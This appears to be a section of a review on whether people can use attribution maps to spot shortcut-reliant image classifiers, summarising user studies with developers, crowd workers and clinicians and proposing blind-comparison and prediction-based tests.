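Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested maps and readers on several kinds of fault. They grouped the faults by whether each came from the training data, the network's weights or the test images. The experiments on maps and those on readers used different networks but similar faults.

| Fault | Effect on the maps | Readers' reaction |
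| --- | --- | --- |
| Backgrounds tied to classes | Background highlighted | Unsure |
| Wrong training labels | Little visible change | Rejected the network for its wrong answers |
| Weights reset to random values | Some methods ignored resets in the upper layers | Rejected it for its wrong answers |
| Test images of an unfamiliar kind | Maps sometimes looked normal | Rejected it for its wrong answers |

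The experiment on the first fault, reliance on the background, used a training set with all the birds pasted onto a sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The trained network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had certainly learned the shortcut. The experiment then compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. Structural similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods and below 0.1 for the other two, which use the square or the variance of noisy gradients. All 15 reached at least 0.78 against a second target, but this target was easier to match because it weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, and so included any tendency of the method to highlight edges.

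To test whether maps can be used to find wrong labels, researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and one with the wrong label. The maps' similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, so a reader could hardly have found the mislabelled images this way. The maps may still have been accurate. Training accuracy was about 93%, and if that was measured against the flipped labels, the network may have learned as few as a third of them. Its map should look normal for an image whose wrong label it had not learned. Ranking training images by how much training on each one changed the network's error on that same image worked better. With that ranking, a person would have to check 11% of the training set, on average, to find a mislabelled image.

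For the study of readers, 54 people from a university mailing list played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breed and a map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the classifier was ready for customers. The mean ratings for the normal network and the one trained on spurious backgrounds were:

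| Maps | Normal network | Spurious backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Most participants said that the spurious network's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attribution maps. That seems too harsh for gradient and SmoothGrad maps, where the rating fell by more than a point and a half. But the study had no group without maps, and the photographs themselves showed every Chihuahua against the same blue sky, which may have made people suspicious. (In the same group's 2022 study, people who saw only predictions rated a spurious network no lower than a normal one, so the maps probably did contribute.)

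With the other faults, participants mostly relied on the predicted breeds, which they could see were wrong. This cue is usually missing when people try to diagnose shortcuts from same-source images, because a network that uses an artefact usually classifies those images correctly.

### Predicting the network's answers

People may like a map without understanding the network any better. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore asked 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers to predict a network's answers. Each person saw five images with the network's answers, and most groups also saw a map for each image. They then guessed its answers to seven new images without maps, and went through this cycle three times. One group never saw maps. Another saw placebo maps, which marked whatever stood out in the image and made no use of the network. The score for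 a method is

utility = (share of answers guessed correctly after seeing maps) / (share guessed correctly without maps)

combined over the three rounds. The first task repeated the huskies and wolves, with the network wrong on half of the images so that knowing the animals would not help. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that differ in small details such as their veins. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, two ImageNet classes that a ResNet50 often confuses, again with half of its answers wrong. An asterisk marks scores significantly better than having no maps.

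| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last round with huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. This is stronger evidence than the original experiment provided, because different people saw each kind of map and a coloured overlay alone, used as a placebo, did not help.

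No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights a fox's ear, the reader still doesn't know whether the ear's width or its pointed tip mattered. They support this with their finding that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, but that comparison covers only three tasks, which differed in other ways. The ResNet50's mistakes on foxes may instead follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 images. Either way, the fox task resembles the usual start of a diagnosis, when a developer has a set of misclassified images and no suspected cause.

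The methods that scored best on deletion, the faithfulness test that removes the brightest pixels first, were among the least useful to people in the husky and leaf tasks. A developer who chose a method by its deletion score could therefore get less useful maps.

### Doctors as readers

Unlike developers, who use maps to make decisions about a network, doctors mostly use them to make decisions about a patient. But a doctor who recognises a shortcut in a map should ignore the network's advice, so studies of bad advice indirectly test whether doctors can recognise shortcuts. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in December 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. About half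 saw a heatmap with the model's prediction. According to The Hospitalist, each participant had nine cases.

Without any model, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by about nine points with them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted areas of low bone density. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to work out that bone density reveals age, which is harder than recognising snow.

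Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six measured whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice, and two of those found a benefit, both with designs that made readers compare cases or arguments. The better studies of heatmaps found little effect on decisions:

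- Thirty-five neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of brain scans correctly alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The last increase was not significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong.
- Forty-five emergency physicians had Grad-CAM maps during routine work with chest radiographs and did not change their diagnoses.
- In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had drawn these heatmaps by hand, so a poor attribution method can't be the reason.

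Predicted labels can strongly sway experts even without a map. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

Some studies report that explanations improve doctors' diagnoses. In 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reported that explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a rise from 96.7% to 99.9% for three radiologists with Grad-CAM, but they always read each scan without a map before seeing it with one. Neither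 result shows that doctors can detect a shortcut, because explanations from a good model can improve diagnoses without helping anyone recognise a bad model.

Multimodal models, which take both images and text, might one day interpret some of these maps, but no one appears to have tested them on attribution maps in a way comparable to Colin's test of people. *DEXTER* (2025) comes close, but it doesn't use attribution maps. It has a generator make images that suit a class, then describes the classifier's biases in words. It helped show that none of a network's five most important features for the class "dog sled" included a sled.

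### What misleads readers

Readers of the maps are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief. Someone who expects a sound classifier may stop looking once the map is bright on the lungs, and someone who suspects that the classifier relies on a marker may take every bright marker as proof. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that maps which match clinical intuition can hide a weak model. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw".

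An unattractive map can also mislead people about the model. Seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) complained that maps were too broad, missed their target and had misaligned colour scales. Five said they fully distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust, but the fault could have been in the attribution method rather than the model.

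The choice of images matters because a few striking maps may be unrepresentative. In Ribeiro and colleagues' text experiment, people chose the better classifier more often when a program had picked examples that together covered the most important words than when the examples were random. They had no equivalent for images, but examples could now be chosen from SpRAy's clusters. Estimating how often maps go wrong, however, requires a random sample. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 randomly chosen Grad-CAM maps without knowing which model they came from. Only 37 highlighted a slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none marked the lesion's core.

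Colour scales can change a map's appearance without any change in the network. Software often stretches each map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour, so a tag that contributes 0.02 to the score can look as bright as one that contributes 2. Showing the maps of all the networks on one fixed scale, with the numbers beside it, avoids this problem. Thresholds can also hide evidence. For f = 3o + t, a display that blanks everything below half the maximum would show the object and hide the tag, although the tag has a quarter of the attribution. Trying several thresholds helps. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), which tested general explanation tools, found that changing a display so that a model seemed less biased raised trust, even when people still understood the model well.

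The hardest problem is that readers rarely know what a normal map looks like. Suppose a fifth of networks rely on a marker, and the marker is bright in 60% of maps from those networks and in 45% of maps from the rest. After seeing one bright marker, a reader should raise the probability of reliance only from 20% to 25%. Without the 45% figure, the reader can't tell whether the bright marker is evidence of reliance. Visual comparison is also unreliable. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of clothing images from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps had a structural similarity of 0.70, although their pixel rankings had almost no correlation.

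### Making the reading a fair test

A blind comparison with clean networks gives the person reading the maps a reference and limits confirmation bias. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) used part of this design. In that study, 65 graduate students rated maps from three models in random order, without being told which model was which. They rated trust and whether the explanation was sufficient, so a good score would show that people liked the maps. For a diagnosis, raters should be asked which network relies on the suspected artefact.

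Comparing the suspect network with only one clean network is not enough. If the clean network's maps merely look smoother, a reader who always picks the rougher maps could get every pair right for the wrong reason. With 19 clean networks trained from different random starts, a reader with no useful information has a one in 20 chance of picking out the suspect. This applies the logic of DeGrave's random patches to networks, but training so many takes a lot of compute. Comparing the suspect's map with its own maps for other images takes less. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which concerns classifiers that use both images and text, recommends comparing an attribution with the model's usual pattern and then editing the suspected shortcut.

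Writing down the expected map before looking makes it harder to explain away a surprise. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) predicted in advance that maps of the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that maps of false alarms would be less concentrated there than maps of correct detections, and that adding this measure of concentration to the model's confidence would help detect its errors. A developer could do the same for one marker by stating how bright it should be in the map if the network uses it and how bright if it doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises recording a clinician's decision before and after the AI's result, so that changes from right to wrong can be seen.

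These two practices address known biases, but nobody seems to have tested whether they make people better at finding artefacts. The evidence is better for Colin's procedure, which a developer can use directly. After studying the maps, a reader predicts the network's outputs for new images, including some where the artefact and the object point to different classes. A second reader, who has seen the same images and outputs but no maps, predicts the outputs for the same new images. If the first reader predicts no better than the second, the maps have not helped explain the network's behaviour, even if they look convincing.
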